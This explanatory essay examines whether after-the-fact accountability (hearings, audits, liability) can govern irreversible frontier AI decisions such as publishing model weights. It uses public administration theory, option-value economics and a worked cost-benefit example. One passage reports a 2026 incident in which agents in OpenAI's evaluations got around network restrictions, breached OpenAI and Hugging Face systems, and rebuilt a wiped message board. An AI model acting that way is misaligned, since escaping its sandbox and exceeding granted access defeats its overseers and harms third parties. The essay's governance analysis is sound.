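# After-the-Fact Accountability and Frontier AI Decisions That Cannot Be Undone

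## What it means to answer for a decision, and when

After-the-fact accountability means making an official body or a company explain and justify its decisions once they have taken effect. Legislatures, courts, auditors and regulators depend on it. For example, a minister may answer questions in parliament about a policy that is already running, or a central bank governor may testify about last year's interest rates. It is especially important for bodies that lawmakers have made independent of political direction, because an explanation may be nearly all that outsiders can still demand from them.

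Some decisions about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) make this practice harder to rely on. Training, using or releasing such a model may have effects that nobody can later reverse, or that could be reversed only through measures nobody would accept. A hearing six months later may establish that the decision was wrong but leave its effects in place. Whether the hearing was worth holding depends on what one thinks accountability is for. It also depends on a distinction that everyday speech tends to blur, between a body having to answer for a decision and an outsider having the power to stop it.

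### Accountability as a relationship

"Accountability" has too many meanings to be much use without a definition. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 different conceptions of it. Much of the literature, including work on AI, starts from a definition by Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

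This definition is deliberately narrow. In American usage especially, "accountable" is often a term of praise for officials who behave openly and fairly. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) calls this accountability as a virtue, and contrasts it with accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement between two parties. One can check whether such an arrangement exists, but people will keep disagreeing about the virtue because standards of good conduct vary with the role, the country and the period.

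Under this definition, the forum must be a particular person or body, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. A company that only posts a safety report on its website has been transparent, but it has not yet accounted to anyone. The actor must be obliged to give an account, although the obligation can be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. The forum must also be able to question the account. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) applies the definition to AI. Its actors include developers and deployers, its forum might be a court, a supervisor or an auditor, and its account covers such things as the data used, the intended use and the ways the system might malfunction.

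Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them. He thinks an actor who faces no possibility of a sanction is only supplying information, though the sanction need not actually be imposed. He prefers the broader word "consequences" because an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still secure redress, and because bad publicity can end a career just as a formal penalty can. The forum also need not act alone. An audit office, for example, may expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

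Bovens insists that accountability is "in nature retrospective". He was arguing against the European Commission, which had called for wider participation in policy-making as a way to make the European Union more accountable. In his view, consultation may well make a decision more legitimate, but it is an input to a decision not yet made, and the people consulted neither judge the decision-maker nor impose consequences. He would classify and study it separately from accountability. Cranefield and Oren report a "minimal consensus" among scholars of accountability on four points, one of which is that accountability is retrospective.

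Bovens qualifies the claim by noting that accountability is also about prevention and anticipation, because an official who expects a hostile hearing may choose differently. Accounting for the past can also be hard to distinguish from shaping the future. For example, before ministers leave for a council meeting in Brussels, a committee of their own parliament may require them to justify the position they intend to take, and may force them to change it if the committee is not convinced. These hearings meet every part of Bovens's definition except that they take place before the ministers act. He cites the Danish parliament's committee on European affairs as a very active one.

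Bovens lists a veto among the possible consequences, since some forums can block or amend what the actor has decided. For an ordinary policy, this is largely compatible with the idea that actors give their accounts afterwards, because a parliament that dislikes the policy in the autumn can amend it in the spring. But a forum can veto an irreversible decision only while there is still something to block. After that, it can still impose consequences on the actor but can no longer change the decision.

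### Accountability without control

An independent body can be accountable, because answering for a decision is different from being subject to direction. Many writers on the European Union's agencies roughly equated the two. The Union had set up a growing number of agencies, in areas such as medicines, food safety and aviation safety, and had made them formally independent to keep political considerations from influencing their work. Critics then worried that nobody controlled the agencies, but controlling them would have defeated the purpose of creating them.

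Busuioc argues in *Accountability, Control and Independence* (2009) that the dilemma is only apparent and arises because writers use "control" and "accountability" interchangeably. Control means directing, steering or influencing what the agency decides, and to that extent it conflicts with independence, but accountability need not. A government that delegates a power gives up directing how the agency uses it, and therefore needs some way to find out later whether the agency kept to its task.

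Her scheme separates the two by timing. Control before the fact (ex ante) is the mandate, meaning the founding law and related rules that fix the agency's powers, its funding and the limits within which it may act freely. Ongoing control is direct and usually informal interference in what the agency is about to do. Control after the fact (ex post) is accountability in Bovens's sense, a process of information, discussion and evaluation once the agency has acted. Accountability is therefore a form of control that leaves the decision itself to the agency.

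Busuioc borrows a simple formula from the literature on delegation, in which an agency's discretion equals the powers delegated to it minus the control instruments available to its principals (the bodies that delegated the powers). Ongoing control reduces that discretion, possibly to zero, while a hearing about last year's conduct leaves it intact. An agency that nobody steers, but that submits its accounts and sends its director to hearings, is both independent and accountable. Without the hearings and audits, it would have an accountability deficit. Busuioc finds that deficit less worrying if a parent body is quietly telling the agency what to do, because the agency then has little discretion to answer for.

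Busuioc did find that agencies were sometimes quietly told what to do. In interviews, agency directors and members of their management boards described Commission representatives who generally had a single formal vote but much more influence than that. One board member said that "the indirect influence is rather unlimited". Busuioc offers the interviews as a test of plausibility and does not claim that every agency works this way. Still, they give good reason not to infer a body's real independence from its founding statute.

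Her solution is partly a matter of definition. If "accountability" refers only to what happens after a decision, it cannot include directing that decision beforehand. Bovens mentions a rival definition from the political scientist Arthur Lupia, under which an agent is accountable only if the principal can control it, and the conflict returns if we adopt it. The separation is also less clear in practice, since a credible threat to dismiss a director may steer the next decision about as well as an order would. Still, whatever we call it, a body can face questions, judgement and punishment for a decision that nobody outside it could direct.

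The political scientist Jonathan Koppell drew a similar distinction in *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005), a study of ICANN, the corporation that administers the internet's address directory. He argued that conflicting expectations of accountability had made its leaders' work harder, and he sorted those expectations into five dimensions, which Cranefield and Oren describe as follows. Transparency requires an organisation to explain or account for its actions. Liability attaches consequences to performance. Controllability is the ability of one party to induce the behaviour of another. Responsibility means keeping to laws and norms, and responsiveness means attending to what the people served want and need.

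Bovens dislikes this breadth, because the five dimensions do not share a common scale and transparency is at most a means to accountability. Koppell and Busuioc disagree about what the word means. For Koppell, a body that nobody can direct lacks one dimension of accountability, while for Busuioc it is the kind of body that most needs accountability. But both accept that a duty to explain can exist without a power to direct, which is enough for present purposes. The duty to explain and justify is usually called answerability, and controllability can cover any outside power to direct, block or reverse what an actor does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies a recent AI governance framework that also separates the two, listing accountability as one condition of legitimate authority and "corrigibility", which includes the institutional power to compel changes to AI systems,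 as another. An arrangement that fails only one condition still has an identifiable defect.

### A hypothetical AI authority

Suppose a legislature creates an independent authority to develop and run advanced AI systems. The founding statute sets out its tasks and forbids ministers and legislators from giving it instructions. The authority must publish an annual report, open its accounts to the state auditor and send its head to answer questions before a legislative committee. Busuioc describes annual reports, hearings of directors and outside financial scrutiny as common for European agencies. In her terms, the statute is control before the fact, the report and the hearing are accountability, and ongoing control is absent, at least officially. In Koppell's terms, the authority does well on transparency but has almost no controllability.

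Suppose the authority makes one of its models free for anyone to download in March, and the committee takes up the matter in October. Its members question the head for two days and conclude that the reasons for the release were poor. They can censure the head publicly, and depending on the statute, the legislature may be able to refuse the head a second term or cut the authority's budget. It can also amend the law to prohibit the authority from doing the same again. This is accountability in the full sense, and the consequences might be severe, but it does not retrieve the copies that people downloaded in the meantime.

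A licensing authority would face the same difficulty when it grants licences. Private companies would need its permission to develop models, so it could refuse them before anything happened, but nobody would have the same power over the authority. If it granted a licence it should have refused, the legislature would learn the reasons at the next hearing, just as if the authority had run the model itself.

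Busuioc's scheme also helps to locate possible remedies, though it is ambiguous in one respect. Her control before the fact is a mandate that a legislature sets in advance for a whole class of decisions. Reviewing a single decision while it is still open is different, and could fall on either side of her line. A statutory duty to announce each planned release and then wait would be part of the mandate. It would narrow the authority's freedom a little but leave the choice with the authority. If the committee could veto each release, the authority would to that extent no longer be independent.

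Five kinds of decision are at issue, whether the authority makes them itself or licenses a company to make them. All concern a model's weights, the many numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves.

- Starting a training run commits a large amount of computing power to producing a new model, whose abilities its developer can predict only in part.
- Using a model internally means that the developer puts it to work on the developer's own tasks, such as writing software or doing research, before any public release or without one.
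- Giving a model tools and network access lets it run programs, send messages and reach other computers, where otherwise it would only produce text for a person to read.
- Offering a model as a hosted service lets customers send it requests while the weights stay on machines that the developer controls.
- Publishing the weights, known as open-weight release, lets anyone copy the model, run it and alter it.

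Some of these are much easier to reverse than others, and where one cannot be undone, the October hearing could achieve less. Cranefield and Oren describe four remedies that may follow when a public service fails: correcting the error, sanctioning those responsible, compensating those harmed and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. An irreversible decision largely rules out correction. The other three remain available in principle, although compensation works only if money can make good the harm, and a guarantee against recurrence helps only if a similar decision could arise again.

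*Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) finds three purposes of accountability in the literature: democratic control of government, prevention of abuses of power, and learning. A forum can serve all three without reversing a decision. But much of the benefit comes through later decisions, made by people who have learned from an earlier hearing or fear a future one. This leaves open how much an account is worth if the decision that mattered most has already done its damage and nobody can change anything by the time the forum hears about it.

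## The case that accounts given afterwards come too late

In the hypothetical case of the AI authority, seven months passed between the release of the model and the committee's hearing, and by then nobody could retrieve the copies. Someone who concludes that the hearing came too late is probably relying on an argument like this one:

1. An account given after a decision can correct it only by leading to a reversal of the decision, a repair of the harm or a better decision next time.
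2. Some decisions about frontier AI leave no room for reversal, repair or a better next decision.
3. For those decisions, only a check before the decision can correct a mistake.

If all three premises are true, a duty to explain such a decision afterwards cannot correct it, and anyone who wants mistakes corrected has to arrange a check while the decision can still be changed. The argument does not apply to the many AI decisions that a developer can reverse, and it does not establish who should do the checking. None of the premises is quite right as stated, but a weaker version of the argument still holds.

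### What a late account can correct

If a forum finds that a developer was wrong to offer a model as a hosted service, the developer can reverse the decision by withdrawing the model, repair some of the harm by helping other firms close the security holes the model exposed, or test its next model for longer. Sanctions correct mistakes only indirectly. Dismissing the chief executive, for example, does none of these things by itself, though the successor may make better decisions.

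Accounts also establish what happened, give an explanation to those harmed and help voters decide whom to blame. Few people would call an inquiry into a railway accident pointless just because it cannot bring back the passengers who died. The prospect of a hearing may also deter careless decisions. The premise is therefore plausible if "correct" has a narrow meaning, but an argument that starts from it cannot show that late accounts are worthless. At most, it shows that they are badly suited to one purpose, though that purpose matters most when a mistake could kill people.

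A hearing can improve the next decision only if it finishes before that decision is made. If a developer releases a new model every four months and the hearing on one model takes place seven months after its release, the lessons come too late for at least one release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) call this backlog "review debt" in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls frontier AI. It builds up when a developer trains or deploys a new generation of models before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last one. They want developers to publish how long each generation took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Neither number would establish that a model is safe, as they acknowledge, and a long review can still be a bad one. But the two together would give some idea of whether the lessons from one model could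 reach the people deciding about the next in time.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a similar problem. Producing another AI output costs very little, but accounting for a disputed one usually requires somebody to look at the particular case. One of its examples is the American health insurer Cigna, whose claim-review system reportedly let company doctors reject claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors were formally responsible for these decisions but had no time to consider each claim properly. A legislative committee with a few hearing days a year might end up in the same position if the number of AI decisions before it grew a hundredfold.

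### Whether any AI decision is beyond correction

Whether some AI decisions allow no correction depends partly on what counts as irreversible. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project by five years, nobody can go back and use the oil when it would have been available. The same is true of a useful AI model that a reviewer holds back for three months. Both sides of the debate can therefore claim that the loss they fear is irreversible, so calling a loss irreversible is not enough to help us choose between them.

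Sunstein thinks environmentalists who stress irreversibility have two more specific ideas in mind. One comes from economics, where it can be worth paying to keep choices open until more information arrives. The other comes from ethics and concerns losing things that differ in kind from what we might receive in exchange. Such losses need not be infinitely bad, but money does not straightforwardly make up for them. He thinks the economic idea best fits climate change and the ethical one best fits the extinction of a species.

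Both ideas apply to AI. Developers can only partly predict a new model's abilities, so it is valuable to keep choices open. And if a release led to deaths, no amount of compensation would repair the harm. If compensation did count as repair, one could argue that repair is always available at some price, and that the premise is therefore never true.

Irreversible decisions also do not always cause irreversible harm. A developer cannot recall published weights, but if the model turns out to be harmless, there is nothing to correct. Conversely, a developer might switch off a hosted model within minutes but could not take back dangerous instructions that a customer had already copied. The argument depends on whether the harm can be permanent, and how easily a developer can withdraw a model is only a rough guide to that.

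The hardest premise to satisfy is that an AI decision leaves no later decision to improve. Nearly every decision is followed by others, if not by the same developer then by a competitor. The premise would be literally true only if the harm were so large that no comparable decision remained, as with human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Some people in the industry take this possibility seriously. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the alignment of its models, and who put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. But that is one researcher's judgement, and it would be unfortunate if the whole case for earlier checks depended on it.

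A weaker premise is enough. Some AI decisions can be neither reversed nor adequately repaired, and they risk too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. A hearing after one disaster may well prevent another, but nobody would choose to learn this way if a less harmful way were available. This premise is much easier to accept, but it changes the argument, because whether an earlier check is better now depends on the check's drawbacks and how often it works.

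### Control before the point of no return

The remaining premise is that only a check before the decision can correct an irreversible mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues defend something close to it. They define control as the working ability of identifiable people and institutions to notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision, and prevent, interrupt or limit the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Those who hold this ability must also answer for failing to use it when required. They conclude that an irreversible decision is under meaningful control only if someone can prevent or constrain it before its consequences become effectively irreversible, and that the ability to warn, audit, publish a report or recommend a stop is not enough.

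They distinguish technical from institutional control. Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide when that should happen. An off switch gives little protection if nobody has the authority to use it. Legal authority is also of little use without technical control. Once a developer has published a model's weights, for example, a regulator may have full legal authority and still be unable to stop people from running their copies.

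The paper also asks developers to record, for each consequential decision, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. The challenge has to come before the decision. If a developer logs the objections only afterwards, the record can show that somebody heard them but not that they could have changed anything. Even a good record provides only answerability, the paper argues, because accountability requires that the explanation can lead to an appropriate consequence: correction, remediation, institutional change or, where warranted, sanction.

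This is close to Bovens's requirement that the actor may face consequences. Under the paper's own definitions, the October committee can therefore hold the head of the authority accountable, but it lacks control. The paper supports the case for an earlier check, but it doesn't show that late accountability is impossible or empty.

The paper provides fairly thin evidence. It is a proposal, and the authors say that the theories they draw on do not establish that their measures would work. They collect fifty older mechanisms, including quarantine for ships and the rule that two officers must turn their keys together, but only as illustrations. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. However, their central claim about irreversible decisions hardly needs evidence, because if control means being able to change an outcome, it ends when the outcome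 can no longer change. Evidence is still needed on where that point lies for each kind of AI decision, and whether anyone would recognise the danger before then.

The point of no return can also come some time after the decision. A developer that gives a model network access on Monday may be able to withdraw it on Tuesday, before anything serious has happened. The definition covers this case because it includes interrupting an action as well as preventing it. The premise should therefore require a check before the harm becomes permanent. That check can sometimes come after the decision, which makes it easier to arrange.

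With AI agents, which carry out sequences of actions on their own, the time to intervene may be very short. Stanford Law School notes that an agent may combine several steps that used to be separate decision points, so the chance to intervene may have gone by the time a person sees the result. Designers would then have to decide beforehand where review happens and where the agent pauses for a person's judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and treat letting a system run as an irreversible decision if it acts faster than people can respond. They say two people should have to authorise it in advance.

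This argument does not require the checker to have a veto. The National Environmental Policy Act requires United States federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve. According to Sunstein, courts have insisted that agencies prepare their environmental impact statements early enough to consider the effects before making such commitments. This is a duty to explain, much like the duties that apply after a decision, but the agency must meet it while it can still change course. The premise also allows the checker to be a legislature, a regulator or a team inside the company. An internal reviewer with real power to stop a release would satisfy it, although that power might not last long in a race with competitors.

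### What waiting is worth

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. An owner who preserves the area this year can still develop it next year, when they may know more about what it is worth, but once they develop it, they can't use later information to reverse the decision. A comparison of expected costs and benefits that treats the choice as now or never leaves out this difference. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

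The extra value of waiting is option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Many economists call it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older idea about what people will pay for the chance to use something later. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Even someone who is not especially cautious and cares only about the average outcome should count it.

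In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein turned this into the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. He adds a separate principle for catastrophes, under which they should take special precautions against the worst case. An option has a price, so the first principle does not justify every precaution, but it does justify spending more than one would on a harm that could easily be put right.

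For climate change, keeping options open means acting early, because some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries and waiting for better evidence lets them accumulate. For an AI release, it usually means holding back, because a developer that waits can still publish the model next month, but publication cannot be undone. This reasoning assumes that only the developer can decide whether such a model is released. If a competitor is about to publish an equally dangerous model, waiting still sets the developer back but preserves much less.

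The value of waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the 1974 paper assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. This is only partly true of AI. A developer can test a model and let outsiders examine it before release, but some of its abilities may become apparent only when many people use it. If all the useful information came from release, the developer would learn nothing by waiting, and waiting would have no option value. The developer might instead learn from a step it can reverse, such as a small hosted trial before publishing the weights.

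A more technical limit comes from *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980), which compares people who face the same uncertainty today but expect to learn different amounts before their next choice. If the early choice is all or nothing, committing now has the same expected value however much the decider learns later, because no choice remains. Waiting becomes more valuable as the expected information improves, because the decider can act on it. So if waiting is the best choice when the decider expects to learn little, it is still the best choice when they expect to learn more.

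Epstein reached a similar conclusion for a planner who can pave over any fraction of a stretch of farmland but cannot turn highways back into farms. The better the information the planner expects, the less land the planner paves at first. But this result does not extend to every choice about how much to do. In his model of saving, money spent today is not available later, yet a person who expects information earlier may spend either less or more today. Intuitively, better information makes savings more useful, but it may also mean that a smaller reserve is enough. The result was also ambiguous in his model of a firm choosing how much capital to buy.

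Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that there are fewer exceptions than economists believed. They argued that some conditions thought necessary for the result are only sufficient, so it may hold even where those conditions fail. They also redefined the result so that it holds if better information moves the first choice closer to the most flexible one available. They accepted two exceptions but considered them special cases that probably matter little in practice. Fisher co-wrote the original 1974 paper, which may help explain why he defended it. The disagreement concerns only choices of degree.

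Publishing a model's weights is close to all or nothing, so the uncontroversial part of the theory covers it. The size of a training run, or how widely a company uses a model internally, is a matter of degree. For these decisions, expecting to learn more might favour a smaller first step, but we cannot assume that it does.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the main considerations trade off. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

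A developer has a new model that is dangerous with probability *q* = 0.1. If it is safe, releasing it yields a benefit of *B* = 20. If it is dangerous, releasing it causes a loss of *L* = 100. The developer can release it at once or wait for a review, which reduces the benefit of a safe release by *d* = 2. The review catches a share *s* of dangerous models and never blocks a safe one. Once a dangerous model is out, somebody can later undo a share *r* of the harm. The expected values are then:

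- Release at once: (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*(1 − *r*)
- Review first: (1 − *q*)(*B* − *d*) − *q*(1 − *s*)*L*(1 − *r*)

If none of the harm can be undone (*r* = 0), releasing at once is worth 18 − 10 = 8. A perfect review (*s* = 1) removes the whole expected loss of 10, and the delay reduces the expected value by 1.8, so waiting is worth 18 − 1.8 = 16.2. Immediate release would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test because its value is positive, but choosing it would be the mistake that Arrow and Fisher warned about, since waiting is worth more.

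Subtracting one formula from the other shows that review is the better choice when *qLs*(1 − *r*) > (1 − *q*)*d*. The left side is the harm that review prevents and that nobody could have undone later, and the right side is the expected loss from delay. With these figures, the condition becomes *s*(1 − *r*) > 0.18.

| Share of harm undone later (*r*) | Release at once | Review that catches half (*s* = 0.5) | Perfect review (*s* = 1) | Share review must catch to beat release |
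|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 11.2 | 16.2 | more than 18% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 13.7 | 16.2 | more than 36% |
| 0.8 | 16 | 15.2 | 16.2 | more than 90% |
| 0.9 | 17 | 15.7 | 16.2 | no share is enough |

When the harm is fully irreversible, even a poor review is worth the delay, provided it catches at least about one dangerous model in five. A review that catches nothing is worse than no review, because it only adds delay. As more of the harm becomes reparable, the review has to catch more, and once people can later undo more than 82 per cent of the harm, even a perfect review is not worth the delay. Accounts given afterwards can affect this share, *r*. If a prompt inquiry leads to effective repairs, it raises *r* and weakens the case for reviewing beforehand.

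The conclusion also depends on the other figures. Even a perfect review of fully irreversible harm stops being worthwhile if fewer than about 2 per cent of models are dangerous. But if the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 100, a review that catches only a fifth of dangerous models is justified when 1 per cent of models are dangerous. People who disagree about review may therefore agree about irreversibility but disagree about the size or likelihood of the worst case, on which there is very little data.

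The assumption that review never blocks a safe model favors review. If a review caught every dangerous model but also permanently blocked half the safe ones, it would still do slightly better than immediate release, by 8.1 to 8. But a review that caught only half the dangerous models would do worse than immediate release if it blocked more than about a fifth of the safe ones. The calculation also measures harm on a single scale, which makes *r* hard to interpret when the loss is a death and the remedy is money.

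### Two late accounts in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 illustrate how late an account can come. One involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise it from a brief by a scientific panel that the United Nations General Assembly established. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of both companies' systems. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July.

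Most of the damage was probably reversible. Companies can rebuild compromised systems, although they cannot make copied information secret again. OpenAI tried early on to repair the damage by rebuilding a service the agents had been using and wiping their message board, but the agents set up a new board within days of evaluations restarting. OpenAI could still make a better decision next, and the later audit gave it reasons to do so.

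The incident is better evidence about delay. The signs appeared in May and the agents did not reach Hugging Face's live systems until July, so someone could still have prevented that harm. Requiring approval before the evaluations began might not have helped, since people with full access saw the traffic and did not recognise what it meant. Someone with the authority to pause the evaluations until OpenAI had explained the traffic might have done more. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not treat the two-month gap as typical, but they conclude from it that developers should record how long they take to assess a warning sign.

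The other incident involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June 2026, the government learned of it in September, and a hearing followed in October. For about three months, the government could not demand an explanation or take measures of its own because it did not know the access had happened.

Whether the harm was irreversible depends on what, if anything, someone saw or copied, which the dates don't show. An operator can close off access and replace passwords, but if personal health information got out, nobody can make it private again. Even then, people who hear about a disclosure quickly can watch for fraud and may avoid part of the harm. In the terms of the worked example, three months of silence would reduce *r*. Telling the government in June might have prevented much of that reduction without anyone reviewing a decision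 in advance.

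## The case that answering afterwards still shapes decisions

The worked example treated the chance that a model is dangerous, *q* = 0.1, as fixed. But *q* depends partly on how careful the developer is. A developer that expects hostile questions about a release, and perhaps a lawsuit, may well take more care. It might test the model for longer or retrain it to remove a dangerous ability. Suppose this halves *q* to 0.05. If nobody can undo any of the harm, releasing at once is then worth 14 instead of 8, minus the cost of the extra care. A review that caught half the dangerous models was worth only 11.2. On these figures, the prospect of a hearing could do more good than that review, even if the hearing never reversed anything.

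The expectation of a hearing is the best reason to think that late accounts matter for irreversible decisions, because it doesn't require anyone to correct the decision later. Defenders of late accounts can add that a committee judging a release in October knows what happened, while a reviewer in March has to guess, and that the account of one decision can improve the next. But those lessons come too late for the first decision that goes badly wrong, which the expectation of a hearing can still improve if it is strong enough to change what people do.

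### Whether people decide better when they expect questions

Psychologists have tested this by telling some people that they will have to justify their judgements and comparing them with people who expect no questions. Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review of this research, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that accountability reduced some biases, had no effect on others and made some worse. It was most likely to make people think self-critically if they learned of it before forming an opinion and did not know their audience's views. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared about accuracy and how people had reached their judgement.

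The usual explanation is that people avoid mental effort when they can. They can say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, or look for arguments to defend a position they have already taken. When neither shortcut is available, the safest way to prepare is to imagine a critic's objections, and people who do this sometimes discover that the objections are right.

Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience" improves judgement and that most other kinds of accountability do not. "Predecisional" means that people learn before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, though the questioning itself can come later. The October hearing could therefore qualify if the head of the AI authority knew about it before releasing the model in March.

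The other conditions are harder to meet. The head probably knows the committee members' views from their speeches, and a developer that has announced a release date has already committed itself. *Do the Right Thing* tested professionals from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. A developer that knows which safety test a committee cares about might similarly concentrate on that test. A legislature could make its questioners harder to predict by choosing them only after the decision, perhaps by lot, but this extrapolates from the experiments.

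An experiment also differs greatly from a decision worth billions of dollars. In a chapter on intelligence analysts for the National Academies, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers call accountability "no panacea" and recommend careful field trials before anyone adopts a new form of it. The experiments give some reason to expect a well-designed hearing to improve decisions, but we cannot tell from them how much *q* would fall.

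### How a busy forum can still be a threat

A developer has little to fear from a committee that never notices what the developer does. But a legislature can oversee agencies without examining every decision, which would be impossible. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrols", in which Congress itself examines a sample of what agencies do, from "fire alarms", in which it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain. They argued that political scientists had long been wrong to take the rarity of inspections as a sign that Congress had given up on oversight. Members of Congress prefer fire alarms because other people do most of the searching and the resulting cases are ones that voters care about. Under this system, an agency may go years without a hearing and still behave well, because it expects somebody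 to complain if it doesn't.

For AI, the complaints might come from customers, security researchers, employees, rival firms or victims such as Hugging Face. But with some decisions, outsiders have nothing to complain about until it is too late. A developer can use a model internally for months without anyone outside knowing it exists. Fire-alarm oversight also works best when small violations are common and visible, so that complaints about them bring in the forum before a large violation occurs.

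The forum also has to know which complaints to believe. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Who Controls?*, studied how a non-expert legislator can learn from experts. They identify four conditions that help: the informant has visibly given something up to act, lying carries a penalty, the informant wants the same outcome as the legislator, or someone can verify the claim. In one of their examples, an informant receives $11 if the legislator rejects a proposal, $19 if the legislator accepts proposal X, and $24 if the legislator accepts proposal Y. Lying to get X accepted therefore gains the informant $8, and lying to get Y accepted gains $13, so a $10 penalty deters only the first lie.

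This suggests caution about complaints from a rival developer, which might gain far more from a competitor's delay than it would lose if caught raising a false alarm. A complaint from an engineer who risks their job deserves more weight. However, Lupia and McCubbins modelled a legislature that learns about a proposal before voting on it, and a committee that hears about a release only afterwards cannot vote on it beforehand.

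Two studies of the United States Congress measure the effects of hearings and give rather different impressions. Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, collected 14,431 "infractions", meaning criticisms of federal agencies in inspectors' reports, lists of management problems and newspaper editorials. He checked whether Congress held a hearing on each one within a year and whether it reappeared in the following year. Infractions that received a hearing were 18.5 per cent less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. An average year had 656 infractions, of which 239 recurred, and he estimates that hearings prevented another 47 from recurring.

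In one of his cases, Congress ordered the road safety agency to build a system for collecting accident claims by mid-2002, after failed Firestone tyres had killed more than a hundred people. The agency was slow, and members of a House subcommittee criticised its head at a hearing that year. The agency completed the first phase nine months later, and two years after that it used the data to issue a recall. This is a good example of learning between decisions, although the learning began after the deaths.

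Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, found a much smaller effect. They studied improper payments, such as Medicare payments for medically unnecessary treatment, because members of both parties want fewer of them and anyone can compare agencies by the share of money they misspend. In the years after an official testified about the problem, the agency's rate of improper payments fell, but only by about a tenth of the one per cent annual improvement that the White House budget office has cited as a success. Despite two decades of hearings and five statutes, the average rate in programmes that had to audit their payments rose from 4.0 per cent in 2005 to 5.9 per cent in 2021.

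The findings may differ because Feinstein tracks whether critics raise a problem again, while Ban and Hill measure its size. An agency can resolve a particular complaint without making its whole payment system more accurate. If that explains the difference, hearings might work better for AI releases, which are few and specific, than for improper payments. But Congress does not choose its hearings at random, and neither study can completely rule out that the agencies Congress questioned would have improved anyway.

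More importantly, both studies measure what changes after a hearing, while deterrence concerns what agencies do because a hearing might happen. The studies don't count an agency that behaves well for this reason as a success. Ban and Hill acknowledge that they measure only the effect of additional hearings, on top of the standing threat of oversight. Measuring the effect of the threat itself would require similar agencies that faced no oversight, and these are hard to find.

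### Judging by what happened

Reviewing a model before release requires estimating how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. A court that hears a claim afterwards only has to establish what the harm was and who caused it. Shavell (2011) similarly argues in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that the state needs to know the expected harm of a dangerous activity to set the right tax on it, while under liability it only has to make people pay for the harm they cause. This is an advantage of liability for frontier AI, because nobody is very good at predicting what a new model will do.

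Outcomes don't reliably show whether a decision was good. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) gives the example of a lender whose loans go bad. The lender controls the algorithm that approves the loans, but not who applies or what happens to the economy, so a regulator who looks only at defaults risks punishing bad luck. The reverse problem may be worse for AI. If a developer releases models without testing them and one in ten is dangerous, nine out of ten of its reckless decisions will turn out well, and a forum that waits for harm will not examine them.

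Gillis and colleagues suggest a partial solution: separating the stage that a rule covers from the stage at which somebody checks compliance. A rule might require a developer to run certain tests after training and before release. The regulator could examine the tests before release, or examine them only if something goes wrong, which saves the cost of many audits. If the regulator waits, the developer gives its account late, but the forum judges what the developer knew and did at the time, so luck matters less. Gillis and colleagues still see an advantage in checking before release, because a regulator that waits cannot prevent the harm.

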